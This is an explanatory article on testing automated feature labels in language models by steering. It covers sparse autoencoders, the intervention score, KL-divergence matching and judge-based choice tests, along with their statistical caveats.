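# Testing feature labels by the effects of steering

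## Features, labels and steering: what an output-side test adds

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often split a model's internal activity into many small components, called features, and give each one a short label in ordinary language. There may be millions of features, so another language model usually writes the labels, based on passages in which each feature is active. The label is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, but people also use it to predict what the feature does. For instance, when they want a model to write about a subject, they strengthen the feature whose label names that subject. In a steering test, the experimenter checks this prediction by strengthening the feature, letting the model write, and comparing the text with the label.

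A label that describes what activates a feature may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but pushes the model's output towards war when amplified. A sensible description needs both observations. The feature promotes the concept of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". Someone who knew it only as "competitive business news" would expect steering to produce more talk of markets, and someone who knew it only as "war" would look for it in accounts of battles, though it is mostly active elsewhere.

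### Why a feature has two sides

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds something to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Changing the vector partway through the model can therefore change which words come out, but the effect depends on all the later layers.

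A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the vector at one layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Writing $x$ for the model's vector, their SAE first computes how active each feature $i$ is:

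$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ another learned constant. Training penalises both the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total activity of the features, so that few of them are active at once. The three SAEs in the Claude work had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token fewer than 300 were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The part it misses will matter below.

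*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's encoder direction, which reads from the residual stream, from its decoder direction, which writes into it. The equations don't require the two vectors to be equal, and letting them differ helps separate features whose writing directions overlap. Suppose two features write in the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Projecting $x$ onto (1, 0) to measure the first feature would also pick up 0.6 of any activity in the second. Reading along (1, −0.75) avoids this, because its dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. The cosine similarity between the first feature's reading and writing vectors is then 0.8, where 1 would mean they point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular.

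Real dictionaries show the same pattern to varying degrees. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the average cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57, and it was lower for features that lay close to others. Liu and Deng found high alignment in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more awkward case in SAEs that keep only the few strongest features on each token. Such an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a concept while the matching encoder direction almost never produces an activation strong enough to be kept. Anyone comparing decoder directions would still count the concept as found.

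Even close alignment would not settle the matter. A feature that recognises a business context may be useful to the model because some other word tends to come next in that context, and later layers can use the vector it writes in several ways.

### How labels arise, and how researchers usually check them

The usual procedure labels a feature from the text that activates it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through their models and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a concise description of what the snippets had in common. Many pipelines show the explainer only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues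 found that this produces specific labels that leave out much of the feature's weaker activity, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce labels too vague to be useful. They put the cost at about $200 per million features, which partly explains the method's popularity.

Two of their checks recur throughout this literature. In detection, a judge model reads the label and decides which of several whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

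Both are input-side tests, and a label such as "competitive business news" could do well on both without mentioning war. More passages or a better judge would not help, since the missing fact is not in the passages. Templeton and colleagues concede that their own examples of activating text do not show what a feature does, since a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function. On two prompts, they found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the model's output. Two prompts are few, but the figure suggests that the features most active on a passage need not be the ones that most affect the output.

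Still, labels from activating text often do predict effects, at least for carefully chosen features. One feature in the Claude work was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on a spelling mistake in English prose, so "code error" was a fair label for its inputs. When the team forced the feature to three times its maximum activity on code without a bug, the model produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on code with a bug, the model printed the result that correct code would have given. Setting another feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, to ten times its maximum led the model to describe itself as the bridge. These successes were not guaranteed, because the labels came from activating text alone and the bridge feature was normally inactive on the prompt used. But the team had picked features with straightforward interpretations, and a few successes can't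 show how often labels predict effects. Measuring that requires a test over many features, such as the intervention score of Paulo and colleagues, which measures how much more probable a label becomes given steered text.

### Adding, clamping and removing

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the decoder direction to the model's vector, as in the formula that Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, give:

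$$x' = x + \lambda d_i$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the push, which is the same whether or not the feature was already active.

Clamping instead fixes the feature's activity at a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues split the vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder, $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, change one feature in the reconstruction, and put the remainder back:

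$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i + \varepsilon = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The right-hand side shows that clamping is addition with a coefficient that varies from token to token. Clamping the feature to $c$ is the same as adding $c\,d_i$ where the feature is inactive, but not where it is already active.

Including the remainder $\varepsilon$ isolates the effect of changing the feature. Without it, the later layers would receive an approximation of $x$ even with the feature unchanged. That approximation can lack up to 35% of the variance, which could alter the text by itself, so a judge comparing steered with unsteered text would see the effects of two changes. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) treats the remainder as an optional correction for this loss. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses plain addition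 for its main results, which avoids the problem, and tests clamping as an alternative. It also tests clamping the feature only when it is below the target value, which made no significant difference to steering performance.

Setting $c = 0$ removes the feature altogether, which researchers call zero-ablation:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Liu and Deng rely on ablation, which changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive and so measures what the feature contributes in the contexts where it normally activates. Ablating the trade-war feature in a newspaper's business pages, for example, would presumably make "war" a less likely continuation. Amplification is possible on any prompt, so amplifying the same feature in the middle of a recipe would show whether its effect carries over to text where it is normally inactive.

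A feature may not have the same effect in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how comparable a feature's effects are across contexts, and cites earlier work in which steering effects varied with the prompt and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Describing what a feature does in a single phrase assumes that its effects are fairly consistent, and so does a test that averages over a few prompts.

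### Measuring how hard one has pushed

Coefficients are a poor common scale for testing features, because the same coefficient would barely affect some features and make the text incoherent for others. In the Claude experiments, the clamping value needed for an interesting effect varied by feature. It was usually beyond any value the feature reached on ordinary text, perhaps because related features that would normally be active alongside it stayed off. At around 100 times the feature's maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

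Many studies therefore fix how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence. If $p$ gives the probabilities without steering and $q$ those with it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. Take a model with only two possible next tokens after "The two countries are heading for a trade": "deal", with probability 0.9, and "war", with probability 0.1. Suppose that steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.23. A harder push, to 0.4 and 0.6, gives about 0.55. With no change the divergence is zero. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ in the first case gives 0.31 rather than 0.23.

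Paulo and colleagues define steering strength as this quantity averaged over prompts, with the unsteered model as $p$. They compare labels only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, and that output is trivial to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose clamping values that give divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, close to those of the two pushes in the example.

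### An early warning from GPT-2

The first direct evidence that well-rated labels could fail on the output side came in 2023 and concerned neurons, the individual units of a model's layers, rather than SAE features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 of them. To rate each label, GPT-4 used it to guess the neuron's activity on a few excerpts, and the rating was the correlation between the guessed and actual activity. About 1,700 labels (0.6%) were rated 0.8 or higher. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran new tests on a random sample of 300 of these.

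Their input-side test treated a label as the claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. To test the first half of that claim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the strings its label covered (precision 0.64), and the label covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall 0.50). Labels scored 0.56 on the combined measure when paired with their own neurons and zero when paired with random ones, so they did carry information, but they were much less accurate than their ratings implied. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook"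 after the word "on", and did not respond to weekdays without "on" before them.

The choice of excerpts explains the high ratings. GPT-4's rating used ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but five random excerpts will hardly ever include "2001", so the label can still get a perfect rating.

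The output-side test needed tasks that GPT-2 XL always solves and whose answer depends on the labelled concept. For example, the model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter records a neuron's value on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and inserts it while the model processes the first. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. Huang and colleagues built two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with 256 pairs per task. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons, choosing those in a layer whose labels named the concept with the highest ratings. For comparison, they swapped random groups of the same size, and groups whose activity correlated best with the concept's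 words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the groups chosen by label did about as well as random groups. Groups chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance but far worse than the groups chosen by correlation. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour, and they reported no evidence that the neurons mediated the concepts in their labels.

Part of the problem may be using neurons as the unit, since even the most effective groups contained hundreds of them. But that can't be the whole explanation. The groups chosen by correlation changed the model's answers far more often, so the layers did contain neurons that carried these concepts, and the ratings did not identify them. The correlation method also used neuron activity, so the failure lay in turning that activity into an English description and giving it a misleadingly high score.

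An advantage of the swap over most steering experiments is that the inserted value comes from a real prompt and so stays within the neuron's normal range. A drawback is that the swap can show that a neuron does not carry the concept in its label, but not what the neuron does instead. Open-ended text from a steered model at least gives a reader something to describe. The general warning that labels derived from activations can fail a causal test was no longer controversial by 2026, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) treats it as established.

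## Scoring a label by how much steered text reveals it

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that it needed an output-side score while labelling features of its language model Pythia. One feature was active mainly on function words and punctuation, and the explainer model could find nothing that the passages had in common. The vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes, was more helpful because it began with "her", "she" and "herself". A good label would be something like "promotes gendered pronouns", but a judge would struggle to use it in a detection test, because the judge would have to work out where Pythia was likely to write a pronoun next. In a blog post that July, EleutherAI concluded that such labels needed a causal score. The intervention score, which Paulo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference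 ICML in 2025, is an attempt to supply one.

### The formula

To score a label $z$, Paulo and colleagues compare text that the model writes while they steer the feature with text that it writes normally:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation of it drawn from the steered model's distribution $G_I(x)$, and $g$ is a continuation drawn from the unsteered model's distribution $G(x)$. $M$ is the judge model, and $p_M(z \mid i)$ is the probability it assigns to the wording of the label given the steered text. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. So $S$ is the average increase in the label's log-probability when the judge is given steered instead of unsteered text. $S$ is zero if steering makes the label no easier to guess, and negative if steering makes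 it harder.

One feature at layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation. The following example uses this feature with invented numbers. Suppose the prompt is "The firm has spent years protecting its", and the unsteered model continues "customers from online fraud". From this text, the judge gives the label "reputation" a log-probability of −9, or about 1 in 8,100. The steered model continues "good name among investors", and the label's log-probability rises to −6, or about 1 in 400. The difference is 3, and since $e^3 \approx 20$, steering has made the label about 20 times more likely. On a second prompt, the steered text contains nothing about reputation, and the label's log-probability falls from −9 to −9.5. The average difference over the two prompts is 1.25, a factor of about 3.5.

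The score depends only on how much a label's log-probability changes between the two continuations. The label "companies" might have a log-probability of −5 after both continuations of the first prompt, because the prompt already mentions the firm. It would then score zero, even though it fits both texts better than "reputation" does.

Bayes' rule gives another way to read the score. For a judge whose probabilities are consistent with one another,

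$$\log \frac{p(z \mid i)}{p(z \mid g)} = \log \frac{p(i \mid z)}{p(i)} - \log \frac{p(g \mid z)}{p(g)}$$

The right-hand side is how much the label would help the judge predict the steered text, minus how much it would help with the unsteered text. That is close to what someone choosing a feature to steer wants from a label. Real models are only roughly consistent, so the equality is approximate. But working from text to label is easier for the judge, which has to assign a probability to a few words instead of a whole passage. The paper's surprisal score, an input-side test, works from label to text. Paulo and colleagues think it needs improvement because it agreed least with their other scores.

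The formula does little to penalise labels for details that the steered text doesn't support. A model's log-probability for a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the label were "reputation of opera singers", the word "reputation" would gain about 3 as before. The other words would be about equally improbable after either text, so their contributions would mostly cancel. The label would keep nearly all of its score even though the steered text had nothing to do with opera. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores take no account of a label's length. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different output score, which measures how much of the steering's upward push on tokens falls on tokens that fit the label, and subtracts an amount for fitting tokens that steering suppresses. This penalises some unsupported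 details, but not those whose tokens steering leaves unchanged.

### From prompts to a score

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues rank passages of 64 tokens by the feature's peak activity and take eight from each fifth of the ranking, 40 in all. They use 10 to write the label and 30 to score it. They turn each passage into a prompt by cutting it just after the first token on which the feature is active, so the feature is inactive on all earlier tokens in the prompt. A passage can therefore rank in the top fifth because of a token near its end, while its prompt stops at an earlier token where the feature is much weaker.

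They leave out features that are active on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens in their sample. In the SAEs with 131,000 features per layer, this leaves about 30% of the features without a score on average.

To write the label, Paulo and colleagues steer the feature at the last token of each of the 10 prompts and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. They give these lists and three worked examples to the explainer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which summarises what the feature promotes. In one worked example, the probability of "4" rises by 0.11 after the start of a sentence about an inequality, and the probability of "one" rises by 0.14 after "For some reason" and by 0.1 after an unfinished sentence about insurance. The label for this example is "numbers". They use token lists rather than longer steered text because they found that the lists made the prompt more concise and precise.

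To score a label, they add a multiple of the decoder direction at the last prompt token and every token after it, and the model generates up to eight new tokens. They collect one steered and one unsteered continuation for each of the 30 prompts. The judge is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They chose it because base models give better calibrated probabilities. They give the judge sample passages, each followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something, such as Asia, numbers, or fruits and vegetables. The new passage comes last, followed by the same sentence with the label being tested, and the formula uses the probability the judge assigns to that label.

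A base model has only the samples to go by, so they matter. One sample starts with a definition from information theory and then oddly mentions "her" and "she". The right answer is the pronouns, which should encourage the judge to look for what is out of place in a passage instead of naming its topic.

A score based on thirty pairs of short texts is noisy. If the difference in log-probability had a standard deviation of 3 across prompts (another invented figure), the standard error of a feature's score would be 3/√30, or about 0.55. That is tolerable when averaging over hundreds of features, but it would make it hard to tell which of two decent labels for the same feature is better.

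### Why the strength has to match

Scores are compared only at equal KL divergence because almost any feature would score high if steered hard enough. If steering made the model write "banana" eight times whatever the prompt, the explainer would choose the label "banana" and the judge would easily guess it. A random direction might score just as high. To match the divergence, Paulo and colleagues run a binary search over the steering coefficient for each feature and each target value. They measure the divergence on the scoring prompts, raise or lower the coefficient, and stop once the divergence is within 10% of the target. Sometimes a larger coefficient gives a smaller divergence, and then the search can end further from the target.

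KL divergence suits this purpose because it measures how visible the steering is. It equals the average evidence against steering that an ideal reader would get from a single token sampled from the unsteered model. Features with equal divergence are therefore about equally noticeable in the next token, so differences in score depend more on whether a label can capture the change.

Paulo and colleagues put the unsteered model first when computing the divergence, so steering can make an unlikely word common without raising the divergence much. Suppose that steering raises the probability of "reputation" from 0.0001 to 0.2 and shrinks every other token's probability in proportion. The divergence is then 0.22, whereas it would be 1.34 with the order reversed. If steering had the same effect at each of eight tokens, the word would appear in about 83% of the continuations. A moderate divergence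 can therefore make an effect obvious within eight tokens if the feature promotes a few particular words. A feature that slightly changes the probability of many tokens, for instance by making the tone more formal, would be much harder to recognise at the same divergence.

The match is also loose because the target is an average, so one feature can meet it with a modest effect on every prompt and another with a drastic effect on a few. Another reason is that the divergence covers only the first token after the prompt, while the judge reads up to eight, and the effect can grow or fade over those tokens.

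### What the two baselines rule out

For one baseline, Paulo and colleagues build an SAE from 131,072 random directions and keep only the 50 most active on each token, roughly as many as are active in the Gemma SAEs. They run the whole procedure on it, including writing the labels. For the other baseline, they shuffle the labels among the real features, separately for each layer and steering strength.

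At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, about three quarters of the way through the model, real features scored higher than random directions, especially under stronger steering. Real labels also scored higher than shuffled ones. The scores of real features rose with depth, probably because later layers are closer to the output, but random directions had no describable effect even in late layers.

Shuffled labels help check whether the judge is using the label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) argues that a score is evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label. In the fuzzing tests it examines, the way researchers cropped and marked the passages gave away part of the answer. A rule could exploit this just by checking whether the ninth token was marked. However, the judge models rarely followed such a cue in the few items where it pointed to the wrong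 answer. The judge in the intervention score might have its own biases, such as finding any short noun phrase more plausible after strange text. But that would raise the scores of shuffled and real labels equally, so it can't explain the gap between them.

The random directions control for a different problem, that an explainer might find some pattern in any ten lists of tokens and a judge might then find it again. In that case, random directions would have scored as well as real features, but they scored worse.

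Both comparisons are fairly easy to pass. A shuffled label usually concerns something unrelated, so the real one only has to be roughly right. Paulo and colleagues mention earlier findings that many labels cannot distinguish a feature from others with similar decoder directions. Swapping labels only between such neighbours would show how precise output-side labels are. Random directions are also an easy comparison, since they presumably mix many unrelated effects. A direction found without an SAE would better test what the SAE adds.

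### Label and score draw on the same effects

The explainer writes the label from the tokens that steering makes more likely. The judge then scores the label on text the model sampled from similarly altered probabilities. Since the scoring prompts are separate from the ten labelling prompts, a label can't score well by describing a quirk of those ten. But both sets of prompts come from the same population and are used with the same intervention. A high score therefore means that steering promotes a consistent set of tokens on that kind of prompt, and that Llama 3.1 8B can name the set and recognise it from the name.

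*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats explaining and verifying as separate processes and considers whether each method's check is independent of its explanation. The intervention score only partly meets that standard. The language model itself produces the steered text, so a label that misdescribes the effect can fail the test. But the test covers little beyond what the explainer was already given.

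A cruder form of the problem is copying. Language models tend to repeat earlier words, so if a feature promotes the word "reputation" and its label is "reputation", the judge may raise the label's probability merely because the word is in the passage. Neither baseline would detect this, because a shuffled label normally lacks the promoted words and a random direction promotes tokens with no common word to copy. One remedy would be to score a paraphrase such as "how others regard someone", or to keep only the steered passages that don't contain the label's words.

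*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scored paraphrases alongside the original labels, but on input-side tests. It warns that shared biases may make the labels look more robust than they are, because one model, Gemini Flash, both wrote and judged the paraphrases. The same caution applies to the intervention score, where versions of Llama 3.1 8B both write and judge the labels.

The formula can also score activation-based labels, not just those written from lists of promoted tokens. A high score would then show that the label predicted the effect of steering, because the explainer would have seen only text that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues did not report that experiment. They compared the fuzzing scores of activation-based labels with the intervention scores of output-centric ones. Their results are good evidence that many features have an effect one can name, but they do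 not measure how well activation-based labels predict it.

### Short texts, a small judge and familiar prompts

Eight tokens are enough to reveal a promoted word, but not a change in how an argument develops or a document is laid out, or whether the text later becomes incoherent. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents as interpretability researchers, includes ratings of how well a steered model still follows its instructions. In one task about clinical symptoms, steering along a direction submitted by the model GLM-5.2 turned a simple self-introduction into a rambling medical history. An intervention score based on the first eight tokens might well count that as a success for the label. Both baselines use equally short texts, so they don't correct for this.

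The size of the judge is probably a smaller problem. In the input-side tests of Paulo and colleagues, replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with the 8-billion one lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. Random labels scored about 0.51 on both, so the small judge kept most of the margin over random labels. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the label to predict a feature's activity. That model scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These results concern a different task, but they suggest that a model of this size uses the label. The gap between real and shuffled labels on the intervention score also suggests this.

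A weak judge mainly makes low scores hard to interpret, because a low score could mean that the feature has no describable effect, that the explainer missed the effect, or that the judge failed to recognise a good label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, raise this problem for label-based scores in general and propose measures that need no label. A simpler precaution is to add a second judge. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol rescore labels that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written and judged, and the two models agreed on whether an output label passed in 87.1% of cases.

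All of the prompts stop at a token where the feature is already active, and steering adds to that activity. Liu and colleagues also intervene in activating contexts by default, because they want to know what the feature does when the model uses it normally. But people who steer a model usually want the effect on any prompt a user types. A label could score well on activating prompts and still mislead them, and neither baseline would reveal this because both also use activating prompts.

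Prompts that activate a feature can also hide a real effect of steering. For example, a feature might be active in recipes and promote the names of foods. The unsteered continuation of a recipe will mention food anyway, so steering can do little to make the label easier to identify. The same feature might score much higher on prompts about tax law. This could be one reason Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores.

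### Use since publication

The pipeline is now maintained as delphi, an open-source library for writing and scoring labels. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the guide to version 0.1.3 of the library, covers the paper's four input-side scores and the older simulation score, which Bills and colleagues used to rate their GPT-2 labels, but it has no instructions for the intervention score. The scripts that reproduce the paper's experiments are in an older branch of the code, so someone who follows the current guide would probably not come across the score.

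Later researchers have mostly adopted the input-side tests, and papers that report the intervention score itself are hard to find. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) has a judge sort 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages for each feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) runs a similar test with delphi and counts a feature as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8. The reputation feature scored 0.6 on detection in Paulo and colleagues' work, so it would fail that threshold even though its effect on the output is easy to describe. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, rank competing labels by seven measures, three of them adapted from Paulo and colleagues. They offer an optional steering test but leave it out of the ranking by default.

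A likely reason is that the intervention score takes more compute than the input-side tests, which can reuse one stored record of when each feature was active. The intervention score requires a search for the right coefficient, then fresh text from the model for every feature and strength. It also requires the judge's probability for each token of the label, which companies that sell access to closed models often do not provide.

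Leaving out output-side scores affects the labels that people write. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an AI agent a steering tool that used KL divergence to find a suitable strength, hoping the agent would notice features best described by their effects. The agent seldom used the tool because steering did not improve its detection and fuzzing scores. A human expert labeled one feature as anticipating a next token related to applications, and that label scored 55% on detection. Delphi's label for the same feature described only the input pattern and scored 85.5%.

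Researchers who do test effects have usually changed the measure. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) credits Paulo and colleagues with the idea of output features but avoids written labels, arguing that they introduce errors of their own. It checks whether steering promotes the tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection, using a single pass through the model on the prompt "In my experience,". *SAEExplainer* (2026) keeps the search for a fixed KL divergence but starts from open-ended prompts such as "I think". It also generates text while amplifying two random features, for comparison with the target feature's text.

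## Tests in which a judge picks out or rates steered text

Showing a judge model some steered text and asking it a question is simpler than using the model to compute the intervention score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show the judge three sets of texts, only one of which comes from steering the labelled feature, and ask which set fits the label. Other researchers ask the judge to rate how strongly steered text expresses the concept in the label. Any chat model can answer either question, but interpreting the resulting percentages and scores takes some care.

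### One label and three sets of texts

In the choice test, the steered model continues three short openings: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:". It continues each one four times, writing up to 25 tokens, with the feature clamped to a different value each time. Two values are positive and two are negative, and in each pair one causes a KL divergence of 0.25 and the other 0.5. This gives 12 texts for the labelled feature. The experimenters produce 12 more for each of two randomly chosen features, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, reads all 36. It must give a brief reason and then name one set, even if none seems to fit.

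One feature in the paper has the label "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". When this feature was amplified, the model wrote about a public health emergency in the United States, an epidemic of flies at a restaurant and an invasion of worms in a barn. The flies and worms suggest that the feature promotes the vocabulary of crisis, whether or not the crisis is global. The label doesn't capture this, but a judge should still pick this set of texts easily, because the label only has to fit it better than it fits the other two sets.

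Most features are presumably inactive after "I think", so the choice test is closer than the intervention score to steering a model on an arbitrary prompt. Its texts are also about three times as long, which leaves more room for a topic to emerge.

The design controls for judges that ignore the label. The experimenters make all three sets in the same way, from features picked at random, so only the label distinguishes the right set from the others. A judge that simply prefers vivid or repetitive text would still be right only a third of the time, so a poor judge can lower the accuracy but can't raise it above chance. Paulo and colleagues needed a separate run with shuffled labels to rule out such biases.

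The judge's instructions favour a label that lists the promoted words over an equally correct paraphrase, because they tell the judge to look for the label's literal words as well as its ideas and warn it against far-fetched connections. The intervention score has a similar weakness.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Since a guess is right one time in three, the raw accuracy makes labels look better than they are. Suppose that the judge recognises the right set for a share $r$ of the labels and guesses evenly on the rest. The accuracy $a$ is then

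$$a = r + \frac{1-r}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

An accuracy of 50% means that the judge recognised about 25% of the labels and guessed right on a third of the other 75%. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of activation-based labels, which corresponds to recognising about 24%. The best figures for residual-stream features, around 66%, correspond to recognising about 49%. At the low end, activation-based labels for SAE features from the MLP layers of GPT-2 small reached 34%, which corresponds to recognising 1% and is indistinguishable from guessing. (MLP layers are one of the two kinds of component that write into the residual stream.)

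The correction also widens the error bars by half. The Gemma average covers about 2,000 features and has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.2 points, which becomes ±3.3 points for the share recognised. These estimates are precise enough to compare kinds of label, but differences of two or three points in raw accuracy mean little.

Assuming that the judge either recognises a set or guesses blindly is a simplification, because a vague label might let it rule out one of the wrong sets but not the other. If every label did that, accuracy would again be 50%, even though no label was good enough to identify its feature. The published averages are consistent with both this case and one in which a quarter of the labels are excellent and the rest useless. Running several trials per label would separate the two cases, because in the second some labels would pass every time.

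Gur-Arieh and colleagues run one trial per label, which is enough to estimate an average but not to assess any single label. At 50% accuracy, the judge recognises 25 out of 100 labels and guesses right on another 25, so a label that has passed once has an even chance of being one the judge recognised. If recognised labels always pass and guesses are independent, a second pass raises that chance to 75% and a third to 90%. The repeats would need fresh text from the labelled feature as well as new distractors, because otherwise a chance resemblance between the label and one set of 12 texts would help the label pass every time.

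Lucky passes matter when researchers use the test as a filter. To compare two kinds of label by hand on 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered labels that had passed both the choice test and an input-side test. The filter removes many bad labels, but some that remain probably passed by luck. A failure is more informative than a pass because, under the simple model, a recognised label never fails. A failure therefore points to a bad label, an effect that can't be described or a mistake by the judge.

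### Comparing the judge with people

To check whether GPT-4o mini was a reasonable judge, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the same task to three graduate students. The students read labels for 100 features, half from Gemma 2 2B and half from Llama 3.1 8B, and chose among the same three sets of texts. The researchers applied a published test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person each agree with the other two. The model may fall short by a margin, which the researchers set at 0.15 because the annotators were graduate students.

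The judge had a winning rate of 1 (p = 0.03), meaning that it passed the comparison with each of the three students. It could still have disagreed with them or been wrong in some cases. If the students had often disagreed with one another, the judge would have had little agreement to match.

In this task, though, the experimenters know the right answer, because they know which feature they steered. They report that the judge did better than the students, and suggest that people find it hard to notice slight changes spread over many texts. Replacing GPT-4o mini with people would therefore probably have lowered the accuracies. A stronger model might raise them, so some labels that failed may be better than they seem.

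All the labels in this check came from the vocabulary projection, so they tend to share words with the steered text. The check is weaker evidence of how well the judge handles activation-based labels, which can be less directly linked to the text. In a second exercise, six graduate students rated three kinds of labels for 100 Gemma features, and their ratings broadly matched the automated results. Labels from the vocabulary projection did slightly worse on the output side than in the automated test, so the judge may be somewhat biased toward them.

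### Easy distractors and mixed signs

Two features chosen at random usually have little to do with the labelled one, so even a very broad label can pass. Suppose that features fall evenly into 20 fields, such as medicine, sport and law, and that a label names only the field. Neither distractor shares the field about 90% of the time, and then the judge picks the right set. If it guesses between sets from the same field, its overall accuracy is about 95%. A label reading "sport" would thus do almost as well as "penalty shoot-outs". (The number of fields is invented, but the conclusion holds for any large number.)

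A search for a subject can return many features with similar labels, so people choosing a feature to steer often need labels that make finer distinctions. Using distractors with similar decoder directions would test whether labels do this, as would swapping labels between neighbours in the case of the intervention score. The resulting drop in accuracy would show how much of a label's success comes from naming the general area.

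Half of the texts in each set come from negative clamping values. In the epidemics example, these texts concern a pair of films, the difficulty of getting a job and instructions for software development. They contain nothing about crises, as one would expect from pushing the feature the other way. So the judge must find the concept in six texts even though the other six lack it. The judge's instructions make this harder by describing all the texts as the result of amplification.

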